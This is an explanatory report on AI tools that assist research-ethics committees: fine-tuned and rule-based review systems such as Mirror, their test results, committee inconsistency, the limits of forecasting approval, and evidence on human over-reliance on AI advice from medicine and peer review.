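The first technique, fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model's internal settings by training it further on a narrower collection of texts. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose doing this in two rounds. The model would first learn from regulations, guidance and the literature on IRBs in general. It would then learn from one institution's past submissions, decision letters, minutes and policies, until its output resembled that board's reasoning.

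The proposal combines this with retrieval. Software converts each stored document into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a member asks about the nurses' survey, the system finds the closest passages, perhaps a policy on research with employees and a letter about an earlier staff survey, and gives them to the model with the question. The board can update a policy by replacing a document, without retraining the model, and members can check which passages the answer used.

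Before using the system, the institution would compare its output with the board's earlier decisions on similar cases. After launch, auditors would keep comparing its recommendations with the final decisions and use the differences to train it further. This part of the plan is valuable because the developers of other tools have mostly not used a committee's decisions as a standard. However, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report no test results and call for pilot studies.

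A model that scores well on such a test has learned to imitate the board's past decisions, including its mistakes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that it could pick up historical blind spots, for example about groups that rarely appeared in past reviews. Grohmann gives the example of a biomedical committee with a bias against qualitative research. Reproducing that bias would make a tool more useful to a researcher who wants to predict the committee's response, but less useful to a committee that wants help noticing what it usually misses.

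### Mirror: turning regulations into checks

Mirror, a system from Fudan University in Shanghai, starts from the written rules. It has one mode for expedited review and another that simulates a full committee (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Mirror*).

In the expedited mode, the software prepares a set of rules before any proposal arrives. It splits regulations and policies into clauses, extracts the rules and merges equivalent ones. It stores every rule in four parts: when the rule applies, who has the duty, whether the rule requires, permits or forbids something, and what the action is. For the nurses' survey, one rule might be that if a study collects identifiable answers, the researcher must describe how she will protect them. Human experts then correct the conditions, because the software makes most of its errors working out when a rule applies.

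Mirror classifies each proposal by the kind of research and who is involved, then selects every stored rule for that combination, not just the rules that look most relevant. Ding and colleagues would rather check some rules needlessly than skip one that applies. A classification error could still do harm, because the proposal would be checked against the wrong set of rules.

Next, Mirror searches the application for evidence on each rule. It finds the twenty passages closest in meaning to the rule, ranks them again with a more careful method and keeps five. A language model called EthicsLLM reads the rule and the five passages, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the application complies, and explains it with references to the passages. The final report has a summary of the main risks and an appendix with every verdict. A staff member who doubts a verdict can check the rule and the evidence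 behind it, which is much harder with a general chatbot's essay.

EthicsLLM is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 41,000 questions and answers that another model had generated from books, papers, regulations and expert statements.

Mirror's expedited mode was tested on 100 real applications with identifying details removed. Experts had marked which rules each application broke and where. Three general-purpose models reviewed the applications first on their own, and then inside Mirror's system with the same rules and retrieved passages as EthicsLLM.

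| Model | Recall alone | Precision alone | Recall inside Mirror | Precision inside Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EthicsLLM | not tested | not tested | 0.94 | 0.76 |

For every 100 violations that the experts had marked, the complete system found about 94 and reported about 29 others that the experts had not marked. GPT-4.1 on its own found 15 and reported about 54 others. DeepSeek-V3 inside Mirror raised the fewest false alarms of any model but missed more than half of the violations.

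The improvement in GPT-4.1 is perhaps the most useful result, because the same model's recall rose from 0.15 to 0.63 when it answered one narrow question at a time and was given the relevant passages. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the experts marked violations of specific rules and the model had no list of rules when it scored 0.15. But a researcher who pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks whether it complies doesn't give the chatbot a list of rules either.

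The table doesn't show that a small specialised model beats the best general ones, because Ding and colleagues ran this test with step-by-step reasoning switched off and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. On separate questions about interpreting ethics review rules, EthicsLLM scored 66%, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering, scored 82%. A model like that might do better still inside Mirror, but nobody has published results for one.

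The experts' marks are also not committee decisions. Ding and colleagues do not report what any committee decided about the 100 applications, or how often the experts agreed. A committee can approve an application that breaks a minor rule once it is corrected, and can reject one that breaks no written rule because the study would teach too little to justify its risks. Most of the applications were for standard life-science studies, and few were for high-risk trials or sensitive social studies, on which reviewers might differ more.

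Mirror's design assumes that expedited review consists mostly of applying well-defined rules. That doesn't fit American practice very well, because an expedited reviewer there must also decide whether the risks are "reasonable". A rule base can check that an application discusses the risks, but judging whether they are reasonable is a different task, which this test did not measure.

### A simulated committee

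Mirror's other mode is for proposals that need such judgement. It runs several copies of a language model, each with a different role. Six play the members that Chinese regulations call for: experts in ethics, life sciences, medicine, law and the field of the study, and a representative of the public. Another plays the researcher, and another plays a secretary who doesn't vote.

The six "members" first review the proposal separately under ten headings, such as consent, fairness and data protection. Each then questions the "researcher" about its concerns for a limited number of rounds, and drops a concern if the answer is good enough. The secretary compiles the remaining concerns into a report and records disagreements.

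Ding and colleagues had no public records of committee deliberations to test Mirror against, so senior ethics experts wrote ten realistic proposals with problems that no explicit rule covers. Experts then compared Mirror's output with that of general models and commented on it freely. The paper presents the results as two case studies, without scores.

One proposal, for a study of a hereditary disease, planned to test members of the same family. The general models flagged consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Mirror also flagged that the tests might reveal that a child was not biologically related to a parent, and that the proposal had no plan for this. The other proposal was for a trial of a traditional herbal formula. The general models flagged no major concerns, but Mirror requested safety evidence on each ingredient.

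A real committee would probably be glad to have both points. But two cases chosen from ten can't show how often the simulation finds something valuable or raises something pointless. Another weakness is that when the simulated researcher can't answer a question, Mirror treats the concern as unresolved, although the real researcher might have had an answer. The simulation is therefore better at finding gaps in a document than in a researcher's plans.

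### Narrower checks on documents

Much of the work in a committee office is simpler. Staff check whether an information sheet contains what it should and whether the forms agree with each other, and they find the important facts in long protocols. Testers can often check a tool's answers on these tasks against the documents themselves, so the results are easier to interpret, but they are weaker evidence of how well the tool makes ethical judgements.

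A UK study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot checked the information sheets from six clinical trial applications against the Health Research Authority's guidance. The researchers asked each one a fixed set of 32 questions. Some were clerical, such as whether the sheet defined every abbreviation at first use, and others asked whether it contained a required element, such as an explanation of why the person was being invited. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", against 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude was also the most accurate, detected the most departures from the guidance and hallucinated least. It took about 7 minutes, ChatGPT about 14 and Copilot about 23.

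Those rankings are out of date because all three companies have released newer models. But the three products gave noticeably different results on the same sheets, even though an office might have considered them interchangeable, so a test of one is weak evidence about another.

The Japanese study *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract basic facts from a trial's documents. The researchers used a fictional cancer drug trial protocol that the health ministry had published for training reviewers, along with its consent form. They built four custom versions of ChatGPT, each with one extraction task, and ran each version ten times with each model. One assessor compared the output with the original text.

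Both models extracted the study design, risks and benefits correctly every time. For the aims and background, GPT-4o was fully correct in 80% of runs and GPT-4 in 30%, and the rest were partly correct. The perfect scores on risks and benefits are less impressive because the prompts specified which numbered sections of the documents to read, so whoever wrote the prompts had already done part of the task by locating the information.

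Fukataki and colleagues also tried an ordinary prompt, which asked GPT-4o to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits to participants. The custom version had returned the same two benefits in every run, but the ordinary prompt returned between three and eight. Its answers included "protection of personal information", which is a duty researchers owe participants, not a benefit of taking part. A reviewer who relied on that list could overestimate what participants stood to gain, which would affect the judgement of whether the risks were reasonable. Both prompts used the same model, so the difference came from the instructions.

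The models also performed poorly on PDF files with complicated layouts or text stored as images, and did better when the researchers converted the files to Word with standard headings. An office that accepts whatever format applicants send would probably get worse results than the study did.

The University of Pittsburgh's screening of animal-research protocols for common errors is closer to everyday committee work. Hosseini and colleagues report that the systems reached an average precision of 80% or more, so up to about one flag in five was wrong. They don't report recall, so a committee can't tell how many of the common errors the systems missed. The systems had trouble with tables, including those that classify the animals' pain and distress or list drugs and chemicals. Those entries matter a great deal to an animal committee, so an overall average could hide poor results where errors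 do the most harm.

### Comparison with real decisions

None of these tests compared a tool's findings with a committee's decisions on the same set of proposals. The Sephora Kids study comes closest because the IRB's decision is known, but it covers only one proposal, and the researchers compared the AI reports with the ethicists' assessments rather than with the IRB's decision.

Confidentiality makes it hard to test the tools on real applications, which can contain unpublished ideas and details about participants. Fukataki and colleagues consider it inappropriate to put them into cloud services such as ChatGPT. Good decisions to compare the tools' results with are also scarce. The Japanese ministry's training materials include model reviews by experts, but Fukataki and colleagues did not treat them as correct answers because nobody had published evidence that they were. Grohmann plans to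 compare EthicAlly with human assessments if funding allows.

An institution could test a tool on its own past proposals, using a model that runs on its own servers. It would give the tool each proposal as first submitted, then compare the tool's report with the changes the committee required, as recorded in its minutes. Recall would be fairly easy to calculate. Precision would be harder, because a problem that only the tool reported might be a false alarm or something the committee missed. Independent reviewers would have to judge those cases without knowing where each point came from. The institution could also ask a second committee to review some of the same proposals, to find out how closely two committees agree before expecting a tool to match either one.

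## Why can no tool guarantee approval?

Even a tool that did well in such a test could not promise a researcher approval. Grohmann writes that a report from EthicAlly "does not and cannot guarantee" clearance, even for a researcher who follows every suggestion, because its advice reflects a particular ethical outlook that some committees may not share. In one test, EthicAlly accepted a plan to get spoken consent through interpreters from undocumented migrants at an EU border, because carrying papers from foreign researchers could have endangered the migrants. A committee that insists on signed forms could reject the same plan.

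A tool cannot guarantee approval because opinions differ, and also because it has no power to approve a study, has incomplete information about it, and makes mistakes, which may change from one run to the next. Better models would help with some of these problems but not others.

### No power over the decision

Appalachian State's IRB offers a proofreading tool, but the university describes it as drafting support that does not replace the board's official review or approval. If the board finds a problem that the tool missed, the researcher still has to satisfy the board.

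Even the chair of an IRB can't promise approval. If the chair reads the plan to give nurses an experimental sleeping drug and likes it, the study still needs the votes of a majority of the members present at a meeting. The chair can only predict how the others will vote, and a tool can't do more than that, however good its predictions are.

### What the tool doesn't know

A tool has only the text that the researcher gives it. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) lists the ten aspects of every study that the UK's Health Research Authority asks its committees to consider. One is the suitability of the applicant and supporting staff. Suppose the nurses' proposal names a counsellor who will talk to anyone the questions upset. A tool can check that the proposal names someone, but not whether the counsellor has agreed to help or has the right training,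 though a member of the local committee might know that. Similarly, Hosseini and colleagues think AI can't yet fully assess staff expertise, facilities or safety equipment in biosafety review.

The tool may not have all the documents. EthicAlly's report on the surgeon's interview study listed the information sheet, the consent form and the interview guide as missing. A committee would normally want to read all three before deciding, and could object to any of them.

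Some of the information committees use to decide doesn't exist until after submission. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent an identical application to 12 UK committees. Eleven asked for written responses, which had a median length of 941 words. One committee first objected that the consent process "does not seem to be ethical", then accepted it after the researchers supplied more evidence. A tool that checked the application before submission would have had none of this correspondence.

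A researcher can also mislead a tool without meaning to. If she edits her proposal and reruns the tool until the warnings stop, she may have changed only the wording that set them off. The nurses would still face the same risks, and a committee member who asked the right question would find them. Grohmann worries that applicants might also deliberately avoid wording that triggers a flag. EthicAlly did well on disguised proposals in its own test, but Grohmann wants tests with more sophisticated disguises.

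### Missed problems

Mirror, which has the best recall figure for a tool of this kind, found about 94% of the rule violations that experts had marked. Most proposals that need work have more than one problem, which raises the chance that the tool will miss at least one.

Suppose a proposal has five problems and the tool finds each one with probability 0.94, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is 0.94⁵, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of such proposals would reach the committee with at least one problem the tool had missed.

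The assumption of independence is probably wrong, since a badly written proposal may hide several problems at once. But even without that assumption, the tool can't guarantee finding all five problems. It would find them all between 70% of the time, if it never missed more than one problem in the same proposal, and 94% of the time, if it always found either all of them or none. With GPT-4.1 in place of Mirror's own model, recall was 0.63, which would mean finding all five only about 10% of the time, assuming independence.

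A researcher doesn't know how many problems her proposal has, so she wants to know how far to trust a clean report from the tool. That depends on the tool itself and on how common problems are among the proposals it checks.

App State reports that over 80% of applications need edits. Take 80% as the figure, and assume that a tool flags 90% of the applications that need edits and passes 80% of those that don't. The last two numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 100 applications, the results would be:

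| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs edits | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Needs no edits | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the 24 applications that get a clean report, 8 still need edits. A clean report is still useful, because it lowers the chance of edits from 80% to 33%. But a researcher who hears that the tool "catches 90% of problem applications" might well expect a 10% chance of edits after a clean report. To get that chance down to 5%, the tool would have to catch about 99% of the applications that need edits.

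The same tool would look much better at an office where only 20% of applications needed edits, because an application with a clean report would have about a 3% chance of needing them. So an estimate of how reliable a clean report is could be accurate at one university and badly wrong at another.

### Different answers on a second run

If a tool can give different answers about the same proposal, a single report is weaker evidence than it looks. How often this happens varies widely between models and tasks.

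Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 short medical-ethics cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question, and put each case to five models three times, with the randomness setting at its minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all three times in every case it answered. GPT-5 did so in 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%. The typical case was only 18 words, so a tool that has to read a full proposal and write a report on it may be less consistent.

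Harder judgements seem to vary more between runs. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated published studies for possible sources of bias, which, like ethics review, requires reading a long document and judging its methods. It gave identical ratings in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 assessments. Most of the changes were small, and the ratings pointed in the same direction in 90% of the assessments, but for some kinds of bias fewer than half of the ratings were identical across runs. By contrast, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Claude was fully stable over five runs when it scored clinical summaries against a fixed list of criteria.

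In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an automated judge called Jev decided whether texts met set criteria. On one set of texts, only about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five runs, and all of these were on borderline items, where Jev's average estimate was close to 50%. If ethics tools behave the same way, they will be least stable on borderline proposals, where researchers have the most reason to want a prediction.

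Running a tool several times would reveal this kind of instability, but a tool can also give the same bad answer every time. Llama-3-8B, a small, older model in the medical-ethics test, never changed its answer between runs, yet it was the outlier in 13 of the 19 cases where a single model disagreed with the other four.

Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the models in pairs and found that they agreed 79% of the time across all cases, but only 60% on research ethics. The 60% figure comes from nine cases and could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The cases also had no official right answers, so the disagreement doesn't show which models were wrong.

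### Committees disagree with one another

The best test of whether committees agree is the application that Gale and colleagues sent to 12 of them, because the members didn't know it was a test. It described a real trial that would compare continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with withholding them, both of which are common practice. Babies would join the trial unless their parents opted out.

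Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because of the opt-out. One of the three called it "recruitment without consent", while some of the nine raised no concern about it. The result probably overstates how often an ordinary applicant would fail, because the researchers had decided in advance to defend the opt-out rather than give it up. Someone who only wanted approval could have offered a consent form. The committees were also volunteers, since the Health Research Authority asked 88 and 27 agreed to take part.

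The authority also runs its own exercises, in which committees knowingly review an application that has already been through the system. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of two. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers before deciding, and six gave an unfavourable one. Twenty committees reviewed a study of boxes in which babies could sleep beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The committees couldn't question the researchers, which probably made their opinions harsher.

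In the minutes, committees disagreed more about reasons than about outcomes. Those reviewing the herbal medicine trial raised 130 different points, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. On average, those eight made up 23% of the points a committee discussed. The equivalent figure was 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the trial with premature babies. These counts include neutral and favourable comments and depend on the quality of the minutes. Still, they suggest that a tool could predict the outcome fairly well but the list of changes much less accurately.

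American studies show a similar pattern. *Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses* (Mansbach, Acholonu and colleagues, 2007) followed one observational study of children in emergency departments through 34 IRB submissions. The boards considered the study minimal risk in 91% of submissions, yet 13 submissions required no changes, 18 received conditional approval, and three were deferred. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports that 12 IRBs gave a hospital improvement study expedited review, while two sent it to the full board. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent.

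Later evidence is more limited. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes an EU-funded study of the genetics of sepsis. In three countries, decisions differed between centres, and one country let none of its citizens take part. In 2025, Fukataki and colleagues still found large differences in the detail and structure of Japanese review boards' comments. Neither source is a controlled comparison like the British one, so it is hard to tell whether committees have become more consistent since 2016.

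Some of this variation is justified. The trade article *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* quotes Speers, who separates necessary variation, which reflects the different patients that institutions serve, from unnecessary variation, which comes from unfamiliarity with the regulations. Disagreement about whether a study qualifies for expedited review is mostly the unnecessary kind. The dispute over the opt-out is harder to classify because it looks like a real moral disagreement, which more training in the rules might not have settled.

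Peer review offers a comparison based on many more decisions. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about 25.9% of them in 2014 and 23% in 2021, according to *APRES* (2026). One AI model run twice with the same scoring method made much more consistent decisions. But a tool's consistency does not make the committees' decisions easier to predict.

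Suppose 80% of the committees that might receive a proposal would approve it, and nobody knows which committee will receive it. Even a forecaster who had read the proposal and knew how every committee would vote could give it only an 80% chance of approval. Reading the proposal more closely would not make the forecast more accurate.

This limit applies only while the committee is unknown. The nurses' researcher would normally apply to her own university's IRB, and a forecaster who knew that board well might do much better than 80%. How much better depends on whether the board would decide the same case the same way with different members, which none of these studies tested.

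### What better models would change

Better models would help most with errors. If the chance of finding each problem rose from 94% to 99%, the chance of finding all five would rise from 73% to 95%. Results should also vary less between runs, and some models already vary very little on simple questions.

More capable tools would help less with missing information. Such a tool could prompt the researcher for details of the counsellor's training, and an institution could connect it to staff training records. But it would still depend on honest answers, and it couldn't read a reply to the committee that the researcher hadn't yet written.

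Training a model on one board's past decisions, as the Chat-IRB proposal suggests, could reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between boards, but not the differences themselves. Those would shrink only if the boards changed how they work, for example by using the searchable collection of past decisions that Gale and colleagues recommend.

Making a tool more accurate would not give it the power to approve a study. A change in the rules could, but the tool's output would then be the determination itself, so there would be no separate decision to guarantee.

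### A forecast instead of a guarantee

A tool could legitimately offer calibrated forecasts, meaning that committees approve about 80% of the proposals to which it gives an 80% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. A single rejection would break a guarantee, but it wouldn't show that an 80% forecast was wrong. Checking calibration requires comparing many forecasts with the committees' decisions.

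A forecast has to specify what counts as approval. None of the 12 British committees approved the trial with premature babies without a written response from the researchers, but nine eventually approved it. A forecast of approval as submitted would therefore have needed to be very different from a forecast of eventual approval. A researcher with a deadline might find the chance of approval within six weeks more useful than either.

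Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 80% of applications need edits, a tool that gives every applicant an 80% chance of edits is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one proposal from another. The imaginary tool in the table is more useful because it could attach a 33% chance of edits to a clean report and a 95% chance to a flagged one, and both figures would be right on average.

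Asking a chatbot how sure it is won't produce such a figure. Mitsuyama and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and they warn against reading the result as a calibrated probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest median confidence (0.95) but changed its answer between runs in a tenth of the cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (0.75) and never changed its answer. EthicAlly's risk score isn't a forecast either, because nobody has compared its scores with committees' decisions.

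An IRB office could base a real forecast on the same records it would use to test a tool. Those records would leave out researchers who gave up after a bad report, so the forecast might not hold for proposals like theirs. It would also go out of date. If the tool worked and researchers fixed more problems before submitting, fewer applications would need edits, and the figure for a clean report would be closer to the 3% in the second example than the 33% in the first. The office would have to recalculate the figures as applications improved and whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

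## Does a human final decision prevent over-reliance on AI advice?

A human final decision prevents some over-reliance, but how much varies widely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave physicians wrong AI advice on questions they had already answered correctly, then let them make the final decision. The physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when none of the AI's citations seemed to support its advice, but 35% of the time when at least one did.

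Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that one would have rejected after checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is adopting a wrong output, such as agreeing with a tool that the nurses' survey is anonymous when it isn't. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A report that flags no problems can lead to omission errors, but the experiments below mostly measure commission errors because they are easier to count.

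### How advice takes over a decision

People who see an estimate before they settle on their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's initial judgement to the advice that the person ends up moving:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

A reviewer who would have rated the nurses' survey 2 for risk, but settles on 3 after seeing a tool's score of 4, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Going about halfway is generally sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average. It becomes a problem when people move just as far towards bad advice.

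Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI estimate two weeks later. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. The AI's estimate also influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

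Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. A board member with a stack of files to finish before a meeting faces similar time pressure.

A summary can determine a decision in a way that is harder to notice, because a member who has read only the summary has nothing to check it against. In the nurses' survey, that member couldn't tell that the summary left out the plan to keep names for a year. Hosseini and colleagues expect AI reviews to encourage reliance on superficial summaries. Porsdam Mann and colleagues favour such tools, but they also worry that members will engage less if they think the AI has done most of the hard work. Neither group has measured these effects.

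Both groups also fear a gradual loss of skill. Hour-long experiments can't detect this, but Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement relied less on the AI. Members may therefore become easier to mislead if they get less practice at finding problems themselves.

### Experiments on people deciding with AI advice

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as ethics committees would.

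People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This evidence suggests that a tool that helps to redraft a consent form is safer than one that recommends "approve" or "reject".

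It also mattered who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two results from a single research group:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

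People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. Experienced committee members might therefore benefit from a mediocre tool, while the inexperienced reviewers who need help most would be least able to reject its mistakes. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The experiments in this meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most predate fluent chatbots. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, in which physicians trained in AI diagnosed cases using advice with or without errors. KAUST's talk announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), puts the drop in accuracy at 14 percentage points. It describes the comparison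 group as unassisted, but according to the trial's abstract, that group received error-free advice. With that design, the 14 points include both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI advice but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures probably overstate what would happen in practice, because users might stop trusting a real tool that was wrong that often.

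Chanda and colleagues tested a system more like the tools that committees might use. The system, CORA, searched medical documents and cited them in its answers. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer it was cited for, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

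The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the cases in which CORA was wrong, and they kept it in 31 (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who found the advice convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations did not necessarily cause the difference. The difference is still a warning for tools such as Mirror, which supports each verdict with passages from the application. These passages make it possible to check a verdict, but one that looks relevant can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

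Other results are more encouraging. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at identifying from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the classifier could have missed subtler influence.

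Some of the failures may also come from how researchers design experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions that gave participants feedback on whether they were right. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. These are correlations across studies, none of which varied the feedback experimentally.

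If people learn from feedback when to trust a tool, ethics committees are badly placed to learn it. A radiologist may eventually get a biopsy result, but a committee rarely finds out whether its decision was right, since most risky studies end without visible harm and nobody sees the benefits of a study that never ran. Hosseini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily catch mistakes either, because applications and determinations aren't published.

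### How much does a reviewer's check achieve?

A simple formula shows what a human check adds. Suppose a tool recommends an outcome, and the recommendation is wrong at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. The final error rate is the errors that the reviewer misses plus the errors that the reviewer introduces:

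final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Even when a human reviewer makes the final decision, the error rate depends on how many of the tool's errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of its correct recommendations. If the reviewer catches 30% of the tool's errors, the final error rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 8.8%. If the reviewer catches 90%, it is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 2.8%, about a third of the first rate.

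The counts that Chanda and colleagues published are enough to work out real values for all three quantities:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so *c* is 34%. This is lower than the 65% above because it includes the cases in which the physician also started out wrong, none of which ended in a right answer. When CORA was right, the physicians ended up wrong in 67 of 644 cases, mostly by sticking to their own wrong answer, so *w* is about 10%. The formula gives a final error rate of 17.4%.

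That is much better than the physicians' 29.2% without help, but worse than CORA's own 12.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

A check reduces errors only if the reviewer removes more than they add, which requires *c* to be greater than *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*. For the tool that errs 10% of the time, a reviewer with a *w* of 2% has to catch more than 18% of its errors. If the tool erred only 1% of the time, the same reviewer would have to catch more than 198%, which is impossible. As tools improve, a reviewer who stays equally fallible therefore eventually adds more errors than they remove.

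The measure is too crude to settle whether a committee should keep its check, because it counts all errors equally. Overturning a correct "approve" may delay the nurses' researcher by a few weeks, whereas accepting a wrong one could lead to a nurse losing her job. The measure also assumes an agreed standard of what is right, such as the answer keys for dermatology questions. There was no such standard to show which committees had erred when 12 British committees split nine to three over the trial with premature babies.

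### Trials in peer review

Scientific peer review is the closest setting to ethics review in which researchers have run large trials. In both, busy experts read long documents, judge them by loosely defined criteria, and often disagree.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system could comment on passages that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. It could not see the reviewer's scores and did not propose new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments.

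Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected for it. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with their originals, two AI researchers preferred the revision 89% of the time. The feedback didn't significantly change average scores or acceptance rates. Reviewers adopted about 18% of the individual suggestions. Advice ought to be used selectively like this, but the feedback didn't recommend decisions, so the trial was a weak test of whether reviewers defer to AI.

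The AAAI conference went further in its 2026 review, giving each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of responding reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. Nearly half agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and a similar share agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

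The 13.8% may well be too low. People often don't notice that they have anchored on advice, and every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show what they would have decided without one. Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers, and the system found 64% of them. A reviewer who assumed the system had found every error would have missed the other 36%.

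*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, where the organisers randomised which of two policies some papers' reviewers followed. One policy banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban.

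The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier observational study, which found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. The ICML trial is better evidence of a policy's effects because it assigned reviewers to the policies at random instead of letting their preferences decide.

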